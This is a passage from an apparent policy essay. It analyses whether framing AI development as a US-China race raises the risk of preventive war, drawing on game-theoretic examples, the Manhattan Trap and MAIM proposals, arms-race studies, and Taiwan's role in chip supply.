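An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that two states divide something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region. If they went to war today, the declining state would win everything with probability 0.5 and lose everything otherwise. The war would also do lasting damage worth 0.1 per period. War is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period to the declining state. If the whole future counts *w* times as much as the present, the total value of war is

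0.4 + 0.4*w*

The rival is also developing a powerful AI. If it succeeds, the declining state will get 0 in the future. The declining state believes that this will happen with probability *q*. If it doesn't happen, the state keeps its present bargaining power, which is worth 0.4 per period. To buy peace, the rival can offer at most everything there is today, which is 1. The total value of peace is then at most

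1 + 0.4*w*(1 − *q*)

War is worth more than peace to the declining state when *wq* is greater than 1.5, where *q* is the chance it assigns to the shift. If *w* is 10, it gains by attacking whenever that chance is above 15%. Above that threshold, it would fight even if it thought the AI would probably fail. It would also fight if the rival offered it everything today, because the rival could offer nothing more now and the declining state has no reason to trust a promise of future generosity.

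The result depends heavily on the cost of war:

| Cost of war per period | Value of war per period | Belief in the shift needed for war (*w* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Above 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Above 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Above 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Above 90% |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | No belief is high enough |

If the cost of war is set at 0.6 to represent nuclear retaliation, war is worse for the declining state than losing everything peacefully. That state then has no reason to attack, even if it is certain that its rival's AI will succeed.

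The size of the expected loss matters too. With the original war cost of 0.1, if the rival's AI would leave the declining state with 0.3 per period instead of nothing, war would be the better choice only if that state were more than 60% sure of the shift. At 0.35, war would never be the better choice. Believing that AI will merely make the rival stronger is therefore much less dangerous than believing that it will make the rival all-powerful.

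These numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates. The example also makes war look more useful than it might be, because it assumes that war settles the contest for good. A strike on data centres might only delay the rival.

### How race framing enters the calculation

Race framing can raise *q* even though it doesn't change the military balance. When American leaders repeat that whoever wins the AI race will dominate, a Chinese official may hear both a forecast and a statement of intent. In a 2024 essay, for instance, Amodei hoped that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that an American victory would leave the Chinese government with close to 0.

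The same talk can raise *q* in Washington, where officials might come to see a Chinese breakthrough as intolerable. Mateusz, a writer on LessWrong, points out that even the likely winner has some reason to attack, since a strike could remove its remaining chance of losing.

The effect of race rhetoric depends on what else a government knows. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, expects China to watch American AI closely and to get past the security of American labs. If so, China's beliefs should roughly follow the real state of the technology, and speeches would add little. The paper also offers the counterpoint that more of China's influential figures doubt that language models will ever scale up to superintelligence. Race rhetoric probably has the most influence while the technical evidence still supports either view.

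Accurate warnings can raise *q* as well. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the variables that would push a government towards attacking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in *Import AI 430* (2025) and concludes from it that the danger depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. In his view, telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make war more likely, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared.

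Anyone who warns that superintelligence is near and could undo nuclear deterrence raises *q*, including critics of racing. The race framing adds the claim that one country will have this power and the other will be its victim.

### The Manhattan Trap

The best-known version of the war argument turns the case for racing against itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who want the US to race, then ask what a rival would do if it accepted them too. Their argument has six steps:

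1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, which includes the ability to undo a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. Governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would do.
3. The US therefore can't let a rival get there first, so it should race.
4. By the same reasoning, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival.
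5. They would have to stop it before it succeeded, because afterwards they would be helpless.
6. They might expect a limited attack to stay limited, and might prefer the risk of retaliation to certain defeat. Such an attack could use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear weapon.

It follows that racing to superintelligence carries a serious risk of war between great powers. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who uses the assumptions in the first two steps to justify a race must also accept that this risk exists, but they do not claim that the assumptions are true.

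They then consider three conditions under which the US could race without much risk of war, and find problems with each:

- **The rival has not noticed what superintelligence could do.** In that case the rival isn't racing either, so the US has no reason to race.
- **The US can hide how far it has got.** This is unlikely, since a rival could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
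- **The rival thinks it has a good enough chance of winning.** This requires a very close race, with both sides putting almost everything into speed, which rules out the spare time for safety that Aschenbrenner hoped to gain from a lead.

If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the US gains little by racing. Security tight enough to prevent the theft would give China more reason to attack. It might also mean gathering the project in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage.

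The third condition is closest to the present situation. China's best models are less than a year behind America's, so its government has some reason to think it can keep competing. But American chip controls are meant to widen the gap. If Katzke and Futerman are right, more effective controls are more dangerous, at least once both governments believe superintelligence is near.

The sixth step is the weakest because it doesn't follow from the others. A rational government that puts survival first will also fear nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman concede that full-scale retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as an American superintelligence, so their argument only works if the attacker is confident it could keep the war small. In the invented example, this means assuming that the loss from war stays well below 0.5.

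An attack meant to take away a country's lead in what it considers the decisive technology would threaten that country far more than a limited attack like Ukraine's 2025 strikes on Russian airfields. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia to carry out those strikes. Russia lost some aircraft but did not respond with nuclear weapons.

A government that fears coming second could also rush instead of attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this choice by comparing the value of leading with the value of following. Suppose releasing an unsafe AGI first is worth −2 to a state, and letting its rival do so is worth −5. Each state would rather that nobody released it, but each releases it early if it expects the other to. The paper calls this the "suicide region", and a Lowy Institute article argues that Washington and Beijing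 are already in it. That claim seems premature, because the suicide region requires both governments to believe that the technology could ruin them and that the winner takes everything. There is little public evidence that Beijing believes the winner takes everything.

### Reasons to doubt that a government would attack

Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is, and Burdette and Demelash are among the most sceptical. The defence analyst Karl Mueller writes in the Perry World House collection that a race would cause a war only if AI gave some government a motive to attack and deterrence then failed. There are good reasons to doubt that either would happen.

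Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it, which would keep *q* low. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds that neither government yet seems to be thinking in terms of preventive attack. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest.

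Doubt about the technology might not always make war less likely. A summary reposted in Spanish as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger. The declining state in the invented example needed to be only 15% confident, so a leader could consider superintelligence unlikely and still have a motive for war.

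A strike might also fail. The US has hundreds of AI-related targets, and Mazarr argues that neither country could destroy the other's without using nuclear weapons. A data centre is easy to find, but a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to many places. The attacker might start a war and only delay its rival, which would then be angrier and would probably spend even more on AI.

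The strongest objection is based on nuclear deterrence and comes from Fearon. He formulated the commitment problem but doesn't think AGI is likely to create the kind of shift that makes preventive war attractive. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, the stronger side usually won a war between major powers. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, and the side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the bid. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its bombs make it very dangerous to invade, and having thousands more warheads hasn't helped the US coerce it.

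Fearon doubts that AGI could make a state confident enough in a disarming strike or a missile defence to stop fearing nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike has thousands of steps that must all work the first time, and no one can rehearse it. The defender can make it harder with decoys, random movements and hidden warheads. Russia has responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

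If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons weaken the motive for preventive war by increasing the harm an attacker would expect to suffer. They also reduce what the declining state would lose by waiting, since even a much weaker country could still protect its vital interests. In the invented example, a declining state that waits would be left with 0.35 instead of 0.

Fearon acknowledges that his argument would fail if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. In that case, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. He considers that premise useless for policy because it rules out any defence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

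Mueller warns that deterrence could still fail if a government wrongly feared a disarming strike. Rendall and colleagues add that the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to stop the balance from shifting against it, and that a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. But the crisis shows only that leaders will risk nuclear war, not that they will start one, since Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and the crisis ended in a deal.

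### How a race could cause a war that nobody planned

Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways an AI race could make such a crisis more dangerous.

A race would speed up the automation of weapons, leaving leaders less time to decide. A government that was falling behind might even automate part of its nuclear launch system so that it could retaliate after losing its leaders. The Soviet Union built such a system, known as "Dead Hand". Several governments have since pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so.

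AI also makes it harder to judge who is stronger. Tests of AI systems are often unreliable, and a government may not know that a rival has already broken into its networks. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win. Such misjudgment is another of Fearon's explanations for why states fight, and it can lead to war even if neither side expects permanent defeat.

A race could be dangerous even if no country can gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz argues that the US and China might arm themselves heavily with AI to gain such an advantage, fail, and end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars that could spread. Rendall and colleagues think a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

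These routes are easier to believe than a deliberate attack on data centres because they require only mistakes under pressure. However, they depend less on the race framing, because armed forces would adopt AI and misjudge each other's use of it even if nobody expected the contest to have a winner. The framing probably increases the risk by encouraging haste and secrecy.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

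In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each great power would make clear that it would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. It would start with covert operations to spoil the rival's training runs, could move on to open cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. Each power would expect its own attempt to fail, so none would try. The proposal also includes keeping advanced chips from terrorists and staying competitive in AI.

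Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a state will act to stop a rival from acquiring overwhelming power. Katzke and Futerman reason in much the same way and treat this as a reason not to race, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep both sides from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss this plan as an alternative to racing and report its proponents' view that sabotage would cost much less than an enormous investment in winning.

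Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examined the proposal for RAND. Mazarr later restated their main objections:

- **The threat isn't credible.** Neither side could destroy enough targets without nuclear weapons.
- **Nobody would know when to attack.** Progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold, and spies are unlikely to learn enough to justify starting a war.
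- **The threat may encourage speed.** A state that finished before its rival struck could then prevent the attack.
- **It would make both sides jumpy.** Each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a false alarm could start a war.

Mazarr also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because MAIM relies on striking first to keep the peace. The Cold War balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other would always have enough weapons left to retaliate.

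A plan to deter AI development through sabotage looks best in its mildest form, secretly corrupting a training run. This would kill nobody, and the victim might not be sure it had been attacked. But a threat deters only if the target knows about it, and secret sabotage is hard to distinguish from an ordinary technical failure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better surveillance enabled by AI may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If so, states would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking openly.

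*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reached a partly similar result with formal games. In these games mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning neither state can do better by changing only its own strategy, but the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Adding dangers that both states share, such as losing control of AI, can create conditions for cooperation. These results follow from assumed payoffs, and such games can't show that American or Chinese leaders see the payoffs that way.

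Mazarr instead proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they spread out, hide and protect their data centres to make such an attack pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. In the invented example, protection that cut the attacker's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the belief needed for war from 15% to 40%.

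Resilience also makes an AI project more frightening to a rival, because no one can stop it, and this may tempt the rival to attack before the defences are ready. Protection works best alongside some reassurance about what the stronger side will do with its AI, but the commitment problem makes that reassurance hard to give.

### Whether faster development would be safer

Kreps disputes the assumption that a faster race is necessarily more dangerous. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so governments misread each other. She compares this to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the US and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The period would be shorter if AGI arrived sooner and governments could follow progress towards it.

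She also expects AGI itself to help. It could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. If several governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were likely to start a war.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed. She assumes that governments can see published test results and roughly how much compute each developer uses, but she admits that a state may lose out if it reveals its progress while its rival does not. A government that thinks the winner will take everything has strong reasons to hide its progress. Race framing may therefore encourage the speed Kreps wants but discourage the openness that would make it safe.

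Speed also has opposite effects on the two causes of war. It gives governments less time to misjudge each other, but it makes any shift in power more abrupt, and the commitment problem arises from abrupt shifts. If both countries advanced together, Kreps could well be right. If one leapt ahead, the other would only learn from openness how little time it had left. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objects in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, because companies under competitive pressure are already cutting corners on safety.

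Mazarr is also fairly optimistic, but for the opposite reason. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and to take years to produce new factories and weapons. No single step would then be worth a war. His argument fits Powell's theory better than Kreps's does, but it assumes there will be no rapid intelligence explosion.

### What past arms races show

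Political scientists have tested whether arms races lead to war, with mixed results. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers since 1816. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Wallace's evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the 23 cases were pairs of countries that fought in the same world war, and he counted each pair separately. Paul Diehl recounted in 1983 with different rules and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual military build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars had not followed such a build-up.

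Both studies began with disputes, so they left out arms races without disputes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison corrected for this in 2005 by starting with a list of rival states between 1816 and 1993. They looked for periods when both rivals increased their military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for three years. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have armed disputes and to go to war. Katzke and Futerman cite this study for their claim that arms races can cause conflict. Later work by Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found the link mainly in long-running rivalries.

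These studies can show that arms races and wars tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, so hostility between two countries could produce both the arms race and the war. The link also seems to have weakened since 1945. Susan Sample found it among major powers before the Second World War but not afterwards, and nuclear weapons are a likely reason. The older cases are therefore a poor guide to a conflict between the US and China.

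It is also unclear whether the AI race is an arms race in this sense. China's official defence budget grew by just over 7% a year from 2022 to 2025, and American spending grew more slowly, so the two countries would not meet the 2005 study's definition. Most AI funding comes from companies that want customers. The statistics support a general worry about rivals that arm against each other, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of a war over AI.

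### What games and exercises show

Nobody has seen how a race to superintelligence ends, so researchers have simulated one. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman cite the organizers' observation, based on 43 games over four years, that teams that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. They apparently did so because they saw the leader's AI as a threat to their existence.

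The organizers also found that cyberattacks were common, especially for espionage, and that several teams often shared the victory. The games therefore lend some support both to the fear of war and to doubts that a race would have a single winner.

However, the findings come from the facilitators' memories, not from a count of how often each outcome occurred. The game also starts from a race towards transformative AI and is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks. Because no one dies in a simulated war, players are probably bolder than real leaders. The games are useful for discovering how a war might start, but not for estimating how likely one is.

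A RAND exercise comes closer to testing the role of belief. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants discussed the American response to an imagined crisis, "Two Moonshots", with a simulated National Security Advisor. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage argued for a more aggressive response.

This matches the invented example, in which a higher *q* makes forceful action more attractive. But the organizers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who were already hawkish may have been more inclined to see a first-mover advantage. A more aggressive response can also mean spending more or tightening export controls, which is far from war. And the exercise concerned American choices, but China has the most reason to fear an American victory.

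## Whether the race framing raises the risk of war over Taiwan

Taiwan is where the US and China are most likely to fight, with or without AI. China claims the self-governing island and says it will use force if necessary. The US sells Taiwan weapons but doesn't say whether it would defend the island. Taiwan also makes the chips behind the American lead in AI, so a government that thought AI would decide the contest between the two countries would have one more reason to care who controls Taiwan.

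### How much advanced chipmaking is still in Taiwan

In 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for processors more advanced than the 10-nanometre generation, and South Korea had almost all the rest, according to a 2024 report by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that the island produces virtually all of the chips that train and run the leading AI models.

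The dependence on Taiwan goes beyond TSMC. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article of September 2026, Sherry Hsiao's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced processors, but a designer has to rework a chip for another company's process, which usually takes a year or more.

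TSMC's first plant in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips since about the start of 2025, and the company expects its second to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, sooner than planned. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion and 12 facilities, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). But on its October earnings call, which the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn transcribed, TSMC said it would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad.

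Forecasts of the American share of chipmaking vary widely. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip business by the end of his term. Lien Hsien-ming, a Taiwanese economist cited in IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026), thinks this is far too high. The research firm TrendForce gives a figure in between, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. TSMC's own estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, gives no target date and predates the July expansion.

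| Forecast by | What it measures | US share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Chip manufacturing | 50% | 2029 |
| Lien | TSMC's most advanced processes | Under 15% | 2029 |
| TrendForce | World advanced capacity | Over 20% | 2030 |
| BCG and the industry association | World capacity below 10 nanometres | 28% | 2032 |
| TSMC | Its capacity at 2 nanometres and better | About 30% | When the Arizona plants are complete |

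All the forecasts except Trump's leave most of this production outside the US into the 2030s. The US still depends on Taiwan even for chips made in Arizona, because many of them go back there for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted in August 2025 that the US would gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. The later expansion includes packaging plants, which may help but take years to build.

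### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it because a war there would hurt all sides. ZDNet Korea credits it to the journalist Craig Addison, who proposed it in 2000, when Taiwan's chips went mostly into computers and phones. On this view, China won't attack both because it needs the chips and because it knows the US needs them too and will defend Taiwan.

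The argument about China's own needs has three premises:

1. A war would stop the factories, and China could not prevent this.
2. China would lose a great deal if they stopped.
3. Chinese leaders would give that loss enough weight to change their decision.

Taiwan's chip plants would very likely stop working if China seized them by force, because they need a constant supply of foreign chemicals, spare parts, software and technical help. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the lithography machines remotely. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that one of ASML's machines will do more to deter a war over Taiwan than aircraft carriers.

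The second premise has become weaker but is still mostly true. China can't legally buy the best AI chips from TSMC, but it buys many others from Taiwan. It spent about $386 billion on imported chips in 2024, more than on crude oil, and Taiwan was among its largest suppliers. Chinese companies that the US has not blacklisted can still have TSMC make some advanced processors, such as the 3-nanometre phone chip that Xiaomi launched in 2025.

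The third premise is the most doubtful. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite Western threats of severe sanctions, so the prospect of economic loss doesn't always deter a government that wants territory. The Chinese Communist Party has staked some of its legitimacy on unification, so it is hard to know how much economic loss would make it give up that goal. The shield has also never been Taiwan's only protection. The island had no significant chip industry during the crises of the 1950s, when the US Navy and the difficulty of crossing the strait protected it.

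Taiwan doesn't rely on chips alone for deterrence today. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes a growing effort to deter Beijing with swarms of drones, though it faces political and commercial obstacles. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House official, warned in June against spending too little on such defences.

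### Whether chip controls have reduced China's stake

American controls could weaken the shield, because China would lose less from the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories if it already couldn't buy their best chips. In the invented example of preventive war, reducing the losses from war from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered the belief needed for war from 23% to 15%, so even a modest change in China's stake could matter to a government close to the threshold.

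The race framing would substantially raise the risk of war only if Beijing believed that AI chips were a large part of what it would lose by fighting. It probably doesn't, since China would also lose its other chip imports, much of its foreign trade and a great many soldiers.

There is some evidence that China is preparing to do without Taiwan's factories. Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas chipmakers, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, takes this as a sign that China isn't after the factories, because a government planning to capture TSMC would have little reason to reduce its companies' reliance on it. That seems right, but the same policy would also make a war that China might want for other reasons less damaging to it. The proposal shows that Beijing wants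 self-reliance, but not that officials have connected this aim with an attack on Taiwan, since American controls would give them reason enough to want self-reliance anyway.

### Whether a belief in imminent AGI creates a deadline

The race framing matters most for the argument about when China might act against Taiwan. Werner (2024), an early critic to make this argument, pointed out in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that Chinese leaders could also hear what AI companies were telling Washington about an irreversible advantage. If they believed it and thought they were losing, they could try to catch up or to stop AI development altogether, and stopping it might mean taking Taiwan. Triolo warned in *The Cairo Review* that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan "that it would not otherwise have considered".

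Beijing would have to believe all of the following:

- AGI is coming within a few years.
- The US will get there first, and its lead will be permanent.
- Action against Taiwan would prevent this.
- The gain is worth a probable war with the US.

China's public plans focus on using AI in industry and give little sign of the first two beliefs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who take the danger seriously, say it is debatable whether Xi Jinping and other top leaders expect AGI soon, and think Beijing may be betting that the excitement is overblown. Triolo thinks officials in Beijing know of the American belief in a decisive advantage but probably haven't thought through what it would mean. But that was in 2025, and Chinese leaders could change their minds faster than their published plans would show.

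Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that several dates fall close together. Xi has told the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds its congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the US hold presidential elections in 2028. Some AI executives also expect AGI in this period. The overlap might make a crisis harder to handle, but it isn't evidence that AI has influenced China's plans. American officials were already discussing the 2027 military goal in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

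### Whether disabling the factories would help China

The main argument in Powers-Riggs and Bresnick is that China could gain from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories if the US needed them more than China did. The US lead in AI depends on Taiwanese chips that China mostly can't buy, so cutting off the supply would hurt the US more and give China time to catch up. This advantage would shrink as chip plants in Arizona grew, which gives Beijing a reason to act early.

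But stopping production would not remove the chips that American companies already have. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI's median estimates imply, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The US had about 14 million, roughly seven times as many. If the flow of new chips to the US then stopped completely and Huawei kept making 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, its expected output for 2026, China would need about 14 years to close the gap. If Huawei doubled its output every year, China would still need about four years.

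This rough calculation leaves out the chips the US has added in 2026, which would make the gap larger, and the chips that would wear out, which would make it smaller. It also assumes Huawei could keep producing during a war, although China still depends on foreign chipmaking equipment.

The argument works only for a fairly narrow range of timelines. If AGI is a year away, American companies may already have enough chips to build it, and an attack on Taiwan would come too late. If it is 15 years away, factories in Arizona and elsewhere could by then replace much of Taiwan's production. Disabling Taiwan's factories would make the most difference if AGI were perhaps three to seven years away and required far more compute than the US has now.

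Chinese statements offer little support for this motive. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote executives at Huawei and DeepSeek on China's shortage of compute, but no Chinese official who wants to cut off the American supply by force. The closest public statement is from Chen Wenling, chief economist at a state-backed think tank in Beijing, who said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Chen also complained that TSMC was moving production to the US, but wanted China to take the factories and keep them in Taiwan, not destroy them. The statement also comes from a single economist's speech, given six months before ChatGPT appeared.

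### Whether the US has become readier to fight

AI has probably changed Taiwan's value more for Washington than for Beijing, as Hsiao argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article. Beijing wanted the island long before large language models existed, but the US now depends on it for an industry that the US government considers vital.

The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), published on the day of the May summit in Beijing, argues that a country determined to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the chip industry it depends on. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* also gives Taiwan's chip industry as a reason for strong American interest in the island's security. It predicts that the United States and Taiwan will become more dependent on each other under the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on chip supply chains from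 January 2026.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, objects that chips are not worth a war with a nuclear power that cares far more about the island. In his view, TSMC's American investments may come to look like "a large bribe" meant to make Washington defend Taiwan. In theory, the new plants should instead weaken the US's reason to defend Taiwan by making it less dependent on the island's chips. Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican presidential candidate, applied this reasoning in 2023 when he promised to defend Taiwan only until the US could make its own chips.

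The US National Security Strategy of late 2025 says that Taiwan matters partly because of its semiconductors, but mostly because of its location between Northeast and Southeast Asia. Kavanagh (2026), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, sees signs in the same document that some policymakers doubt the US could defeat an invasion. There is also no settled view of what the US should want. In a series of workshops, Brookings and RAND asked experts what outcome American policy was trying to achieve and whether it could do so (Brookings, 2026).

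A stronger American commitment to Taiwan makes an attack more dangerous for China, which should make one less likely. But it could also make an attack more likely by persuading Beijing that the US will never allow unification and that waiting is pointless. If deterrence failed, the US would also be more likely to join the war.

Of the four ways in which AI might raise the risk of war, Chinese sources best support this one. China's 2022 white paper on Taiwan accused the US of using the island to contain China, and American intelligence agencies think Beijing still believes this. If Americans say that Taiwan must stay out of Chinese hands so that the US can win the AI race, they confirm that suspicion. But the suspicion is much older than the race framing, so the framing can have added only a little to it.

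### Why Beijing wants Taiwan

Dan Wang, a technology analyst who has lived in both China and California, writes in his *2025 letter* that China's motives for taking Taiwan are historical and geopolitical. He argues that nobody can take a chip factory by force, and that Beijing had coveted the island for about seven decades before people talked about AI. People often ask him when Beijing intends to seize Taiwan, and he writes that only those in San Francisco insist AI chips are the motive.

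Chinese law supports Wang's argument. Under the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, China may use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major event occurs that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. None of these conditions mentions technology, though the third is vague enough to cover many reasons for giving up on peaceful unification.

Wang's objections are strong against the idea that China would invade Taiwan to capture the factories. They are weaker against the idea that China would attack to disable them, because the factories' fragility would then help the attacker. And although China's claim to Taiwan came first, the AI race could still add a motive for acting on it. Wang responds better to the idea of a disabling attack when he doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage. He expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American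 ones build superintelligence, which would leave China with little reason to risk a war.

AI might even make Taiwan safer. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable, AI can make it unstoppable* argues that if Taiwan became essential to AI as well as chips, more countries would want to defend it, so threatening it would be riskier for China. This extends the second argument for the silicon shield from the US to its allies. Both versions have the same weakness, since making Taiwan indispensable to China's rivals also makes it a better target for anyone who wants to hurt them.

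### Quarantine, blockade, invasion and sabotage

Predictions about the factories depend on what China does. An invasion would put troops on the island. A blockade would use military force to stop ships and aircraft. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would inspect traffic and claim to be enforcing customs law. Sabotage would disable particular factories, for example through a cyberattack, without an attempt to take Taiwan.

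| Action | Likely effect on the factories | What China would gain in the AI contest |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | They keep running | A threat to cut off American supplies later |
| Blockade | They stop when fuel runs short | A slower US, at the cost of its own supplies |
| Invasion | They stop at once, perhaps for years | The same, and no working factories |
| Sabotage | Some stop for days or months | A short delay for the US |

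Freymann (2026) thinks that Washington is preparing for the wrong crisis. *The Real Threat to Taiwan* describes a quarantine in which dozens of Chinese coast guard ships begin "routine customs inspections" of merchant vessels near Taiwan's main ports, and Chinese aviation officials demand flight manifests. In a passage that Doomberg quotes in *Flipping the Script*, AI chips can still reach the US, at least at first. The US would have to choose between escalating a crisis in which nobody had fired a shot and letting China decide what entered and left Taiwan.

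A quarantine of Taiwan would suit a patient China better than one that fears imminent defeat in AI. It would give Beijing control over the US supply of Taiwanese chips without destroying anything, but American AI would keep advancing as long as Beijing let the chips through. A government that believed it had only two years before losing the race would want Taiwan's chip factories to stop. If China chose a quarantine and let the chips through, that would be good evidence that AI was not its main motive.

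A blockade would stop the factories mainly by cutting off their energy. Nearly half of Taiwan's electricity comes from imported natural gas, which is hard to store. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that under a complete blockade the island would run out of gas after about 10 days, coal after seven weeks and oil after 20 weeks. Taiwan would have to ration electricity, and chip plants use a lot of it.

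Sabotaging Taiwan's chip industry fits the AI motive best, because it would slow the US without China having to conquer the island. But the damage would have to be severe, because TSMC has recovered quickly from past disruptions. In 2018 a computer virus that reached its machines by accident disrupted production for about three days. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, the company had most of its equipment running again within a day. An attack that stopped the industry for a year would probably require missiles or the destruction of the power grid, which would look like the start of a war. It would also turn Taiwanese opinion further against unification, so Beijing would be risking its main goal for the sake of AI.

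The US or Taiwan might also destroy the factories. In 2021 the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, to make the island less attractive. This threat would deter China if it wanted the factories, but not if it wanted them gone.

### What a war would cost

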